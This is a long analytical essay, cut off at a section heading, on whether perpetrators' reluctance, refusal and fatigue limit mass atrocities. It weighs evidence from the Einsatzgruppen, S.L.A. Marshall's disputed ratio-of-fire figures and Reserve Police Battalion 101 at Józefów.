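# Reluctance and fatigue among killers as a limit on atrocity

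## The claim that killers run short, and how to test it

Mass atrocities, meaning the killing or torture of large numbers of people who cannot fight back, have so far needed many people to round up, guard and kill the victims. Some of the people who do this work hate it, and some refuse it, collapse under it or desert. This seems to support the hopeful conclusion that a regime can kill only as many people as it can find killers for, and that killers are hard to find and keep.

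The argument is that atrocities need people to carry them out, but most people are reluctant and even the willing wear out. The supply of killers therefore limits the scale of atrocity. This argument also underlies a current worry. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocracies would escape this limit if autonomous agents (machines that select and carry out actions without a person approving each one) did the work.

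Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because a regime may have far more potential killers than it needs. A weaker claim is that reluctance makes atrocity slower or more expensive, or pushes organisers towards other methods. That could be true even where a regime is far from running out of killers.

### Reluctance, refusal, fatigue, breakdown and defection

Writers on the subject often run together several things that would limit killing in different ways.

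Reluctance is unwillingness to kill or torture, whether or not the person goes on to do it. Reluctance alone does not reduce the number of people killed, because a reluctant man who obeys kills as many as an eager one. Refusal is declining an order to kill, openly or by evasion. Fatigue is a decline in a killer's ability or readiness to continue killing, and breakdown is a psychological collapse that takes a killer out of service. Defection means leaving the force that gives the orders, or turning against it. A defector may also take weapons, information or comrades along.

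The case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier with the Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica in July 1995, is a good reason to distinguish a killer's distress from its effect on the killing. *Perpetrator Disgust* (Munch-Jurisic 2022), a philosopher's study of killers who are sickened by their own killing, recounts how he ran into the bushes and vomited after he had shot hundreds of Bosniak men and boys. There is no need to doubt his distress, but it had not prevented those deaths.

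Scholars disagree about what such sickness means. Some see an inborn aversion to killing, while others see a bodily reaction to blood and smell, with no moral content. The answer matters for the ceiling on killing, because a cleaner method would cure a reaction to gore but might not cure an aversion to killing. Munch-Jurisic thinks both readings are too simple. In her view, perpetrators mostly treat their distress as a weakness to overcome, and the most common result is more violence. That result is hard to check because, as she concedes, nobody has independent access to what perpetrators feel. In addition, a man who felt sick and quietly stopped is less likely to end up in a book about atrocity than one who carried on.

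Habituation, the weakening of distress as a person kills repeatedly, helps the organiser. Killing can also do the killer lasting harm. Perpetration-induced traumatic stress means post-traumatic symptoms that come from what a person did rather than from what others did to them. Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust after acting against one's own moral beliefs, or after witnessing such acts. Both can ruin a life, but harm that appears only after the operation has ended cannot have lowered its death toll.

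### A simple model of killing capacity

The deaths that a force can cause are roughly the product of four quantities:

D = N × p × r × t

Here N is the number of people the organiser assigns to the killing, p is the share who take part, r is the number of people each participant kills per day, and t is the number of days each participant serves. In an invented example, 500 people are assigned and 80% take part. If each participant kills two people a day for 50 days, they kill 40,000 people in total.

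Refusal lowers p, fatigue lowers r, breakdown shortens t, and defection lowers N. Reluctance changes none of these terms until it turns into refusal, fatigue, breakdown or defection.

A low p doesn't necessarily mean that anyone refused. Einsatzgruppe A was one of the mobile SS and police units that shot Jews behind the German front. Jürgen Matthäus, a historian at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, said in an interview with Waitman Wade Beorn (*The Einsatzgruppen with Jürgen Matthäus*) that the unit had 990 members in late 1941, including 170 drivers and more than 50 translators. A driver who never fired a shot may have had no objection to the shooting, and the unit could not have worked without drivers.

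The formula treats t as if it counted for as much as the other three quantities. It does so only while nobody fills the gaps. Replacement means filling the place of a killer who refuses or drops out with another person, another method or a machine. Suppose that the organiser keeps N posts and refills each one as it falls vacant. Over a campaign of T days the toll is then

D = N × p × r × T

and t has dropped out. Its only remaining effect is on how many people pass through the posts, which is N × T / t. In the invented example, a 200-day campaign kills 160,000 people whether the killers last 50 days each or 25. In the one case the organiser needs 2,000 people over the campaign, in the other 4,000.

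Length of service does matter if replacements are slow to arrive. If a post stands empty for g days between one killer and the next, it is occupied for a fraction t / (t + g) of the time. With a gap of two days, cutting service from 50 days to 25 lowers that fraction from 96% to 93%, so the death toll barely changes. With a gap of 50 days, the same cut lowers it from 50% to 33% and prevents a third of the deaths. Length of service also matters if there are fewer than N × T / t possible recruits, because they then run out before the campaign ends. And if newcomers kill more slowly than people used to the work, fast turnover lowers r.

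An organiser can make up for refusal in the same way, by assigning more men. If a fifth of the men will refuse, an organiser who wants 400 killers assigns 500. This fails when there are no spare men or when refusal spreads. The formula cannot represent spreading refusal because it treats p as a fixed share, whereas in a real unit one man's refusal may make the next man's easier. A whole battalion that refuses together, officers included, is a much bigger problem for a regime than the same number of refusers scattered over fifty battalions.

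### Three tests of a binding limit

Killing also needs victims within reach, transport, places to put the dead, and time before the war or the regime ends. Each of these inputs puts a ceiling on the toll, as does N × p × r × t, and the actual toll is the lowest of these ceilings. The input that sets the lowest ceiling is the binding limit, and only more of that input would raise the toll. Evidence that human reluctance capped a given atrocity must pass three tests.

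1. Were willing killers scarce? It is not enough that many of the men were unhappy. There must have been killing that the organisers wanted done and could not find people to do, and the shortage must have come from unwillingness. Armies at war are short of men for every task, including harmless ones.
2. Were they hard to replace? If a refuser's place was filled the next morning, his refusal may have been admirable and still have saved nobody.
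3. Did anything else run out first? If the killing stopped when the victims were dead, or when the front collapsed, more killers would not have raised the toll.

Reluctance and fatigue limit the killing only if the answer is yes to the questions about scarcity and replacement and no to the one about other inputs. Even then, they may only delay the killing, although a delay can save many lives if the regime falls in the meantime.

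These questions apply only to atrocities that took place. If leaders ever dropped a planned massacre because they doubted their men would carry it out, reluctance prevented it, but the decision may have left no trace in any archive. A list of completed genocides will therefore understate the effect of reluctance by an unknown amount.

### The Nazi killing campaign of 1941 to 1944

Much of the argument depends on the history of the German murder of the Jews of Europe. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, four Einsatzgruppen, with about 3,000 members under the SS leader Heinrich Himmler, followed some three million soldiers across the border. At first they shot mainly Jewish men and Communist officials, but over the following weeks and months they began shooting women, children and whole communities. Battalions of the Order Police, Germany's regular police, killed beside them,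 as did army units and auxiliaries recruited locally or from among German captives. The SS also used gas vans, but shooting remained the usual method in the occupied Soviet Union until the Germans retreated. From late 1941 the centre of the killing shifted west to occupied Poland, where the SS set up camps for murder by gas. In Operation Reinhard, from March 1942 to November 1943, the Germans murdered some 1.7 million Jews from occupied Poland, most of them in the gas chambers of Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka, according to Stone's *Quantifying the Holocaust* (2019). Other Jews died at Auschwitz-Birkenau, which was also a labour camp. Matthäus told Beorn that up to 2.5 million Jews were killed in the occupied Soviet Union, roughly 2 million of them by shooting. He put the Einsatzgruppen's own share at between 600,000 and 1.5 million. The range is wide because several agencies shot together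 and few reliable statistics survive.

The campaign shows why the three tests have to stay separate. Beorn, a historian of the Holocaust in the east, pointed out that Nazi leaders complained of having too few people for the killing they planned. The shortage was of men, and 3,000 spread from the Baltic to the Black Sea would have been too few even if all of them had been eager. The leaders responded by adding police battalions and auxiliaries. Matthäus said that some mass shootings stopped in the first winter simply because the ground had frozen too hard for the killers to dig graves. A second wave of killing began in the spring of 1942.

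Stone reconstructed the pace of killing in the Polish camps of Operation Reinhard from railway records. His article for The Conversation, also titled *Quantifying the Holocaust*, describes intense killing rates that "only slowed as victims ran out". *Genetic and phylogeographic evidence for Jewish Holocaust victims*, a study of the dead at Sobibor, likewise reports that the three camps closed once they had served their purpose. But railway records count victims and cannot show how close the camp staff were to their own limit during the worst weeks. The historian Christopher Browning told Laura Geggel, in *1.32 Million Jews Were Killed in Just Three Months During the Holocaust*, that a genocide has an average killing rate and a peak rate. Averages don't help here, because if killers did run short, it would have been at the peak.

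### Why killers' accounts of their own strain are weak evidence

The most vivid evidence for the limit is killers' own accounts of how badly killing affected them. Munch-Jurisic notes that most perpetrators' testimony was given after the events, either by defendants in court or in interviews with journalists many years later. In both settings, speakers have reason to present themselves as more humane and more torn than they were.

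The men of the Einsatzgruppen had a partly legal incentive to describe the killing as a strain. After the war West German courts tried them under the ordinary criminal code, in which murder required base motives. A defendant who had only followed orders, without a motive of his own, counted as an accessory and got a light sentence or none. Matthäus did not connect this rule with stories of strain, but a man who said he had been sick at the edge of the pit could more easily argue that he had not enjoyed the killing. Einsatzgruppen defendants also had a record of misleading people. Otto Ohlendorf, who commanded one of the groups, claimed at his trial that he had received an order to kill all Soviet Jews before the invasion began. The claim shaped historians' accounts for decades, yet according to Matthäus nobody has found evidence of such an order. Historians could also be too ready to believe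 what these men said about strain.

One of the best-known stories of strain comes from Karl Wolff, a senior aide to Himmler, who told it at least twice. In the version he published in 1961, around the time of Adolf Eichmann's trial, Himmler watched a mass shooting at Minsk, staggered, turned green and vomited. In the version he gave the television series *The World at War*, Himmler swayed and nearly fainted but did not vomit. Wolff first said that Himmler had forced him to watch, but later said that he had tried to talk Himmler out of watching. Munch-Jurisic discusses these versions alongside the work of the historian Peter Padfield, who suspects that Wolff invented the vomiting. Witnesses at Wolff's trial testified that Himmler stayed for a second round of shooting and then gave the men a speech on the "sacred necessity" of their task. Some of those present said the speech had strengthened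 their resolve. Genocide scholars have often repeated the story of Himmler's sickness as fact.

What the leaders said about strain during the war is also doubtful evidence, because they had their own use for the theme. *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt's (1963) report on the trial of the official who organised the deportations, describes a trick by which Himmler turned his men's pity for their victims into pity for themselves. A killer could then think about the horrible things he had to watch in the course of duty and how heavily the task weighed on him. In speeches to SS commanders, Himmler praised them for having stuck it out and stayed "decent". These speeches show that strain was a useful theme, but they are poor evidence of how many men suffered, or how badly. Arendt called the trick "probably very effective", but she was reasoning from the speeches and from Eichmann, who by her own account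 could remember only one of Himmler's slogans.

None of this shows that the strain was imaginary. Matthäus allowed that some of the accounts predate the end of the war and that there were real psychological problems. He thought these problems mattered little and said that the Germans generally overcame them "pretty smoothly", though this was an expert's judgement in conversation, not a count of cases. Anwar Congo, who murdered alleged communists in Indonesia in the 1960s, retched on camera while showing the makers of the documentary *The Act of Killing* the rooftop where he had strangled people. Killers in Indonesia had enjoyed impunity, so he had no need to persuade a court. The bias can also run the other way. Wartime records will understate distress if men saw it as weakness and hid it from their comrades and superiors.

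Even an honest killer may not know why he was sick, since people are often wrong about what set off a sudden bodily reaction. His conduct is therefore better evidence for the three tests than his feelings. The useful facts are whether he kept shooting, whether he asked for other duties, and how long his place went unfilled. Unit rosters and reports from the time can show some of this, though perpetrators wrote those too. Victims and bystanders could see who fired and who hung back, but very few victims of the Einsatzgruppen lived to describe it.

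## Do soldiers avoid killing? The evidence from combat

It should be easier to establish whether a soldier fired his rifle than what he felt. The best-known figure comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a newspaperman who served as a US Army historian in the Second World War and claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that most American infantrymen in battle never fired at the enemy. If he was right, and if an aversion to killing held them back, a regime should have great trouble finding men to shoot people who pose no threat. In the formula for killing capacity, his figures would put p, the share who take part, between 0.15 and 0.25. An organiser who wanted 400 killers would then have to assign between 1,600 and about 2,700 men.

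### Marshall's claim and Grossman's theory

Marshall first wrote that a commander should expect no more than a quarter of his men to strike a real blow, even if they were well trained and seasoned. He then gave a lower figure, reporting that on average no more than 15% of the men had fired any weapon at enemy positions or personnel during an entire engagement. Even in the most spirited companies, only one man in four had done so.

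He said the numbers came from interviews. After a night battle on the Pacific island of Makin in November 1943, he gathered the survivors and questioned them together for four days until their accounts fitted into a single story. He took the method to Europe the following year, and in *Men Against Fire* he claimed to have interviewed about 400 infantry companies.

Marshall offered several explanations for why men did not fire. Some were gripped by fear, and others let a willing minority do the shooting. The explanation that lasted was that a civilised upbringing gives the ordinary man a fear of aggression, which unconsciously restrains him from firing. History News Network's *Why Does the NYT Continue to Cite Historian S.L.A. Marshall* also quotes his claim that Army psychiatrists had found that fear of killing caused failure in battle more often than fear of being killed.

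Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer and psychologist, built a general theory on these figures in *On Killing* (1995), which the FBI Academy made required reading. He argued that nearly all healthy people have an inborn resistance to killing other people, so strong that many soldiers will die before they overcome it. He thought only about 2% lack it. He believed modern armies had learned to break this resistance by conditioning, for example by drilling recruits on man-shaped targets. He cited Marshall's later figures of 55% of soldiers firing in Korea and more than 90% in Vietnam as evidence.

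The 2% comes from a wartime finding that after sixty days of continuous fighting 98% of soldiers became psychiatric casualties, while the rest tended towards aggressive, psychopathic personalities. But this finding is about endurance, and a man who breaks down on the sixtieth day may have killed on any of the previous fifty-nine. Grossman also argued that other animals almost never fight their own species to the death, which is wrong as a general rule. Jane Goodall saw one band of chimpanzees wipe out another between 1974 and 1977. Humans might still have an aversion to killing that chimpanzees lack, so the counterexample undermines this argument for the theory without refuting the theory. The theory depends mostly on Marshall's numbers.

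### The missing interviews

Marshall often hinted that he had commanded infantry in combat, but Spiller (1988), in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, found from his service file that he had spent the First World War with an engineer regiment and received his commission after the Armistice. This damages Marshall's credibility, but it is not evidence about whether soldiers fired their rifles.

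*The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot* (1989), by the historian Fredric Smoler in American Heritage, summarizes Spiller's more important findings. Marshall's count of the companies he had interviewed changed from about 400 in the book to 603 in his lectures and "something over 500" by 1957. By his own standard, reconstructing one day of combat took two to four days with each company, so on the most generous reckoning 400 interviews would have kept him busy until October or November 1946, long after the fighting had ended. His surviving notebooks show no sign of the calculations needed for a figure like 15%. John Westover, who assisted him in Europe and was usually present, could not remember him ever asking who had fired. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

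Marshall has had defenders. According to History News Network, Westover himself later wrote that Marshall had conducted perhaps a hundred interviews during the war and read scores more, and that his generalisations "contained the essence of truth". Marshall's grandson said that reports in an El Paso archive, some by other combat historians, confirmed the ratio, but History News Network gives no figures from them.

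A witness from the Korean War helps explain how Marshall's number might have arisen. Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, interviewed Frank Brennan, who as a young lieutenant escorted Marshall to the front two or three times in 1953. Brennan remembered Marshall talking for an hour or two with about half a dozen tired enlisted men in a sandbagged bunker, with no officers among them. Marshall asked open questions about where each man had been and what he had seen, and occasionally jotted something on a pad. The question of who had fired came up incidentally, and Marshall did not press it. Brennan had read *Men Against Fire* in training and asked whether its percentages could be supported. Marshall assured him that they could, but Brennan could not recall a definite answer on whether Marshall had tried to count.

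Brennan was describing a different war, 48 years after the event, so his account cannot prove how Marshall worked in 1944. But it roughly fits Westover's memory and the lack of calculations in the surviving notebooks. Chambers thinks Marshall wanted a dramatic statistic and that the figure was "probably a guess".

The records from Makin, where Marshall first tried his method and applied it most fully, suggest the opposite. The Army's published account of the battle, based on his own manuscript, describes too much shooting. An engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees, and men fired wildly at bushes and treetops. They kept firing even after he admitted that he had seen nobody and had only heard shots. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, found in Marshall's memoirs that he had noticed the wild shooting but decided not to report it,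 because he already believed that too little firing was the serious problem.

That does not mean nearly everyone fired. Marshall had talked to a great many soldiers, so his guess could be roughly right. Engen also found some wartime complaints of infantrymen not firing that were independent of Marshall, almost all of them in US Army reports. But Marshall's figures of 15% and 25% are not measurements, and neither can be used as an estimate of p.

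### Why a rifle stays silent

Even if Marshall had counted the soldiers who fired, and counted them correctly, the figure would not show how many were reluctant to kill. A soldier who does not fire may be unwilling to kill, but he may also be frightened, have nobody to shoot at, be posted where he has no part in the fight, or be holding his fire as good troops do. Marshall's interviews could at best have recorded who fired, not why. A man questioned in front of his comrades has little reason to admit that he was afraid or could not bring himself to kill, and on Marshall's own theory he would not know that he was holding back.

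Engen also points out that Marshall had no time to return to the same companies after later battles, so he could not know whether the same men held their fire every time. If a fixed 20% do all the shooting, the other 80% never fire. If instead each man has an independent 20% chance of firing in any one action, about 89% will have fired by their tenth. Both patterns produce the same ratio in a single interview, but only the first looks like a lasting inner resistance.

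Whether a soldier fires depends more on his position on the battlefield than civilians tend to assume. Harold Leinbaugh, who commanded an American rifle company in Europe and had set out to find the source of Marshall's figures, described a textbook attack by a division of 13,000 men. Commanders hold back one regiment of the division, one battalion of each attacking regiment, one company of each attacking battalion, and one platoon of each attacking company. He estimated that about 1,500 men moved forward against the enemy, though his own assumptions of three units at each level and 125 men to a company give fewer than 700. The rest of the division had no occasion to fire. This explains why many men in a division did not fire better than it explains why men in a company under attack did not, and Marshall's claim was about companies.

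Canadian training in the Second World War demanded fire discipline, which means withholding fire until it will do most damage. A memorandum of May 1944 told soldiers to wait and wait again, even when they were frantic with excitement, because early shots waste ammunition and reveal the shooter's position. An experienced company might therefore fire less than a raw one and would have scored lower on Marshall's statistic as a result. When Samuel Stouffer's team asked American soldiers during the war what mistakes inexperienced replacements made, the soldiers mentioned shooting before they could see a target far more often than freezing.

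Engen's main evidence is more than 150 questionnaires on tactics that Canadian infantry officers filled in during 1944 and 1945, soon after leaving the line. The officers complained that men fired too much and gave away their positions, but none reported a general failure to fire. A few mentioned men who took no real part in the battle, mostly when writing about exhaustion or new arrivals. British and Canadian weapons specialists, who interviewed officers and private soldiers in more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe, also seem to have found no widespread non-firing. Engen concedes that the lack of such reports is not positive evidence that the men fired. Still, officers who wrote candidly about their troops' faults are unlikely to have missed three-quarters of their riflemen doing nothing.

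These sources can provide evidence about fire discipline and, to some extent, fear and the shortage of visible targets. They are weak evidence about reluctance to kill, because an officer can hear that his platoon is firing but cannot tell whether each man is trying to hit anyone. A frightened recruit who empties his rifle into a hedge might still be unwilling to shoot a man whose face he could see. The Canadian evidence therefore shows that Marshall's claim does not hold universally, but it does not prove that soldiers found killing easy.

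### Korea and Vietnam

*Commentary on Infantry Operations and Weapons Usage in Korea*, which Marshall wrote for an Army research office, is more careful than his famous book. It covers about 50 actions from the winter of 1950 to 1951. Marshall reported that willing participation, where ground and situation allowed it, was more than double the Second World War average, and that men who habitually did not fire had become the exception. He now also allowed for men who could not fire, noting that on a narrow ridge two or three men at the front might be shooting while the rest of the company queued behind them.

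The evidence is still thin. To find out how often carbines misfired, he asked each company for a show of hands, and the results ranged from 30% to 85%. He reported who had fired only by comparison with his own earlier averages, which were not based on a count. The research office's director warned in the foreword that the work was not statistical.

Jordan (2002), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, accepts that more men fired in Korea but disputes the cause. He attributes the rise to smaller squads and more automatic weapons, while Grossman credits training that broke down men's resistance to killing. If Jordan is right, an army can more than double the share of men who fire by changing its equipment and units, without changing how the men feel about killing. A machine gun may also make firing easier for a reluctant man, since he can spray an area without choosing a person to shoot.

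Russell Glenn, an Army veteran with a doctorate in history, conducted a proper survey of men who had served in Vietnam with the 1st Cavalry Division, then polled serving officers as a check. His summary on HistoryNet covers whether men fired and what made them willing to. According to the AbeBooks listing for his book, nearly all American combatants in Vietnam engaged the enemy when they had to.

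Because Glenn questioned veterans, his method can reveal their reasons as well as their conduct. But they were looking back over many years, and few would want to admit that they had left the shooting to their friends. Even if their answers are accurate, they do not refute Grossman, who also believes that nearly everyone fired in Vietnam and attributes this to conditioning. Only evidence from armies without that training can test his theory, which leaves Marshall's figures from the Second World War and the Canadian records that contradict them.

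### Confrontation, emotion and the body

Instead of the ratio, some researchers have studied what happens between people at the moment of violence. Randall Collins, an American sociologist, argued in *Violence: A Micro-sociological Theory* (2008) that face-to-face confrontation produces a tension most people cannot overcome. As a result, he argued, most quarrels end in bluster, and those that turn violent tend to be brief and clumsy. He drew on Marshall and on photographs and recordings of real fights.

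Collins's confrontational tension arises because people fall into a shared rhythm when they interact, and attacking someone goes against that tendency. It is not moral reluctance, nor is it simply fear of injury. He described several ways around it: attacking someone weak or helpless, acting with the support of comrades or an audience, striking from a distance, or avoiding the other person's face. Sometimes, in what Collins called forward panic, the tension builds and then releases when the other side collapses, and the attackers go into a frenzy against people who have stopped resisting.

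His recordings capture conduct directly, so they avoid errors of memory. They show hesitation more clearly than its cause, since a man who holds back out of conscience may look the same on film as one who holds back out of tension.

For *Is It Easy to Kill in War?* (2021), the sociologist Siniša Malešević interviewed former combatants from the wars in Croatia and Bosnia of 1991 to 1995. He found no single emotional response to killing. By his account, what men felt varied with their situation and their ties to those around them, and could change over time. This counts against both a fixed resistance that nearly everybody shares and the idea that killing comes naturally.

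Interviews like these can separate fear from moral reluctance, which a count of rifles cannot, if the speakers understand and admit their feelings. The doubts about Wolff's and Ohlendorf's testimony also apply here, though less strongly. Malešević's interviewees were recalling wars that had led to many prosecutions, so any who had killed unlawfully had good reason to say little.

The clearest evidence isolating an aversion comes from a laboratory. In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked volunteers to carry out pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun into an experimenter's face. The volunteers knew that nobody could be hurt. The researchers measured how much the volunteers' blood vessels narrowed, a bodily sign of an aversive state. The vessels narrowed more during the pretend violence than when people watched someone else perform the same acts or performed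 harmless acts that took as much effort.

This result suggests that something about performing the movement is unpleasant in itself. Watching the same act had less effect, so concern for the victim does not explain the result well. Danger cannot explain it, because there was none, and neither can a missing target or an order to hold fire. The finding supports a modest version of Grossman's idea, limited to bodily reactions. The experiment measured distress in people who were pulling the trigger, so it does not estimate how many would refuse to pull a real one. It also does not show how long such a reaction lasts in someone who kills every day.

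### From armed enemies to unarmed victims

Most reasons for not firing in combat disappear when the victims are unarmed and under guard. The shooter is not in danger, so fear of being killed no longer holds him back. The victims are in plain view, and he is there under orders to shoot them. Soldiers on quiet fronts have sometimes reached an unspoken truce with the enemy, but Engen observes that these truces owed as much to not wanting to die as to not wanting to kill. Captives cannot offer such a truce because they pose no threat. Even a reliable figure for the share of soldiers who fire in battle would therefore be a poor guide to the share who would take part in a massacre.

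Evasion is also harder at an execution than in combat, because an officer can see every rifle. Marshall claimed that nobody else had noticed the soldiers who did not fire, which is at least conceivable on a scattered battlefield. A reluctant man at an execution can still aim wide, but the officer may notice if the victim is left standing.

Grossman's and Collins's theories of resistance both imply that a regime would have little difficulty finding enough shooters for a massacre. Grossman allowed that ordinary men overcome their resistance when they act in a group, when someone in authority orders them to kill, or when the victim is running away. Nearly every organised massacre involves both a group and orders. Grossman also thought that distance made killing easier, though this matters more for bomber and drone crews. Collins considered the victim's helplessness one of the main ways attackers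 get past confrontational tension.

Some of Marshall's practical observations may carry over better than his statistics. He thought men who served a weapon together, such as a machine-gun crew, fired far more reliably than lone riflemen. He also reported that in Korea some sergeants and junior officers had stopped setting an example with their own rifles and instead stood beside each hesitant man until he began to shoot. Those who had tried this repeatedly were sure it worked better. If these impressions are correct, p depends heavily on supervision and shared work, both of which an organiser can arrange.

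Some evidence suggests that support troops abuse the defenceless more often than combat troops do. Ben Shalit, an Israeli military psychologist, reported that support troops behind the lines in the Israeli army broke the military code many times more often than combat troops, and that American troops in Vietnam and German troops in the Soviet Union showed a similar pattern. If resistance to killing were the main restraint, troops not yet hardened by combat should have behaved better. The comparison is imperfect, because troops in the rear meet more civilians and prisoners and so have more chances to harm them.

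A soldier in battle can tell himself that the man opposite would have killed him. Someone who shoots a child has no such excuse, and may feel a moral objection that never arose in combat. Neither Marshall's interviews nor the Canadian questionnaires could have shown this, because the targets in both were armed Germans, Italians or Japanese. Whether a man fired in combat is therefore weak evidence of whether he would murder.

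## Refusing to kill, and what refusal changed

The fullest evidence of what men do when an officer orders them to murder but lets them decline comes from Józefów, a village in the Lublin district of occupied Poland. Reserve Police Battalion 101 of the German Order Police, with nearly 500 men, was sent there on 13 July 1942. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning 1991) reconstructs the day from statements that 210 former members gave to West German investigators in the 1960s and early 1970s.

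Most of the men came from Hamburg and had working-class jobs, such as dock work and truck driving. Their average age was 39, and the police had drafted them because the army thought them too old for the front. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. All had grown up before Hitler took power, and few had been in combat. Browning remarks that they seemed unlikely recruits for mass murder.

### The massacre at Józefów

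In early July the killing in the Lublin district had stalled because the railway line to the death camp at Sobibor was out of use. Odilo Globocnik, the SS and police leader who ran the murder campaign in the district, was anxious to resume. He could not deport the 1,800 Jews of Józefów, so the battalion had orders to send the young men to a labour camp and shoot the other 1,500 or so, who were women, children and old people.

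The battalion's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told his officers about the planned shooting the day before. One of them, a reserve lieutenant whom Browning calls Buchmann and who owned a lumber business in Hamburg, said he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children. He got the job of escorting the labourers to Lublin instead.

At dawn Trapp spoke to the assembled men with tears in his eyes. He said he disliked the orders but they came from above, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others stepped forward too. The men who stepped forward made up less than 3% of the battalion.

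More men dropped out once the shooting began. Several asked the captain of the first company for other duties, and he turned them down. Others asked the first sergeant, who put them on guard along the road. Around midday he also released the older men from his firing squads. In the second company, one policeman killed an old woman and could not go on. Another asked to stop when he found that his second victim was a mother from Kassel, in Germany. A third lasted until the fourth round, when he fired past his victim, ran into the forest and vomited. Some men hung about the trucks trying to look busy, and officers excused others they saw missing on purpose.

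By mid-morning the officers could see that the shooting would not finish before dark, so they moved the third company in from the edge of the village to guard the market place and sent the second company to the forest to shoot. By dusk some 1,500 people were dead. The share of men who took part (p in the formula for killing capacity) fell a little over the day, and the officers made up for it by assigning more men (N). They could do this at once because a massacre also needs guards, drivers and men to search houses, and policemen could switch between these tasks and the firing squad.

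Some of the evasion only postponed deaths. During the roundup the men had orders to shoot infants on the spot, and most of them would not do it. No officer intervened at the time, though one later warned his men to be more energetic. The infants were taken with their mothers to the market place and then to the forest, where they were shot.

Browning concluded that "Trapp's extraordinary offer did not matter", because the battalion still killed everyone it had orders to kill. This is right about the death toll at Józefów, but few men accepted the offer, so his conclusion leaves open what would have happened if 300 had stepped forward.

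Over the following months the officers mostly left the refusers alone and kept them off the "Jew hunts", the patrols that tracked down and shot Jews hiding in the forests. One refuser said that he got extra guard duty and no promotion, and that the officers did not want him on firing squads because to them he was "no man". Buchmann told Trapp that he would take no part in any action against Jews without an explicit order, and Trapp protected him. Headquarters sent the orders for such actions to Buchmann's deputy instead, and his platoon went on killing without him. Buchmann later returned to Hamburg and won a promotion.

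### The share who did not shoot

In *Ordinary Men*, Browning (2024) estimated that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. That puts p, the share who killed, between 0.8 and 0.9. An organiser who wanted 400 killers would have to assign about 445 to 500 men, compared with the 1,600 or more that Marshall's figures for combat would imply.

The estimate is a historian's judgement from testimony, and some men are hard to classify, such as the one who killed one old woman and then stopped. Many of the men also remembered the day in ways that suited them. Those who had stayed in line said they had not heard Trapp's offer or could not remember it, though they did not deny that he had made it.

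Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist who had studied the same battalion, objected that the estimate lacked evidence. He and Browning debated the matter at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in April 1996, and *The "Willing Executioners"/"Ordinary Men" Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) contains their speeches. Browning answered by citing Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter in a German police post at Mir, in Belorussia. Rufeisen remembered that three of the thirteen policemen consistently stayed away from operations against Jews and that nobody seemed to bother them about it. He was not a perpetrator and had no reason to invent scruples for the Germans. Thirteen men are too few to establish a rate, but three of thirteen, or 23%, is close to Browning's upper figure.

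### Browning and Goldhagen on why the others killed

Neither historian thought that the men killed because they feared punishment. They disagreed about what did move them.

Browning puts most weight on conformity. Nearly all the men were horrified at first, he argues, but the battalion had to carry out the shooting whether or not any one man took part, so a man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and risked seeming to reproach them. The battalion was stationed in a hostile country, and a man shunned by his comrades had nobody else to turn to. Most refusers therefore said they were too weak to kill, rather than too good to. This excuse avoided conflict because it implied that a tougher man would have kept shooting.

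Browning compares the men with the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a scientist told them to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Two-thirds went on to the highest level when they could hear the stranger but not see him, 40% when they could also see him, and 30% when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate. At Józefów, too, closeness to the victims made more men stop. But Browning admits that the comparison is loose. Trapp, the commander, wept and disliked his own orders, unlike Milgram's calm scientist, which is one reason Browning thinks pressure from comrades mattered more than deference to authority.

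Goldhagen rejected conformity, obedience and careerism as explanations. He argued that most Germans had long taken for granted an antisemitism which held that Germany had to be rid of the Jews, and that the killers therefore thought the murders necessary and just. He stressed the killers' zeal and cruelty, which peer pressure does not explain well. One policeman from the battalion testified that so many men volunteered for firing squads that the officers had to leave some behind. On a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war, guards under orders to stop the killing murdered 275 of the 580 Jewish women but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them.

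The Helmbrechts case is strong evidence that hatred of Jews could drive killing without pressure from above. Goldhagen's wider claim, that the vast majority of ordinary Germans were ready to kill Jews, is harder to support from his sources. According to Browning, Goldhagen excluded perpetrators' testimony that excused the speaker unless other evidence corroborated it. The rule is a sensible guard against lies, but a policeman who says he hated the work is nearly always excusing himself, so it also removes most of the evidence of reluctance.

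Browning offered two kinds of evidence against the view that such killing required hatred of Jews in particular. First, Germans also killed other groups. Men from the same battalion shot a dozen or more elderly Poles in reprisal for an attack on a German policeman, and German soldiers massacred Italian prisoners and Greek villagers. Second, the battalion included fourteen young men from Luxembourg, which did not share Germany's history of antisemitism. According to one German witness, they took part in every action. Two of them later wrote memoirs that listed every small act of sabotage they could claim, but neither mentioned Jews at all, let alone refusing to shoot them. Browning inferred from this silence that the Luxembourgers had behaved like the rest. That is plausible, but the evidence is one witness's account and an omission from two memoirs.

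On either account the battalion had more than enough killers. Browning thought many of the men were reluctant but did not refuse because they feared letting their comrades down, while Goldhagen thought there was little reluctance to overcome. The dispute matters more for predicting other cases. Goldhagen's argument implies that a regime needs a population that already believes in the murder, whereas Browning asked what group of men could not become killers under similar conditions. Belief and conformity can also work together, and Browning thought years of propaganda had made it easier for the men to conform.

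### The price of refusing

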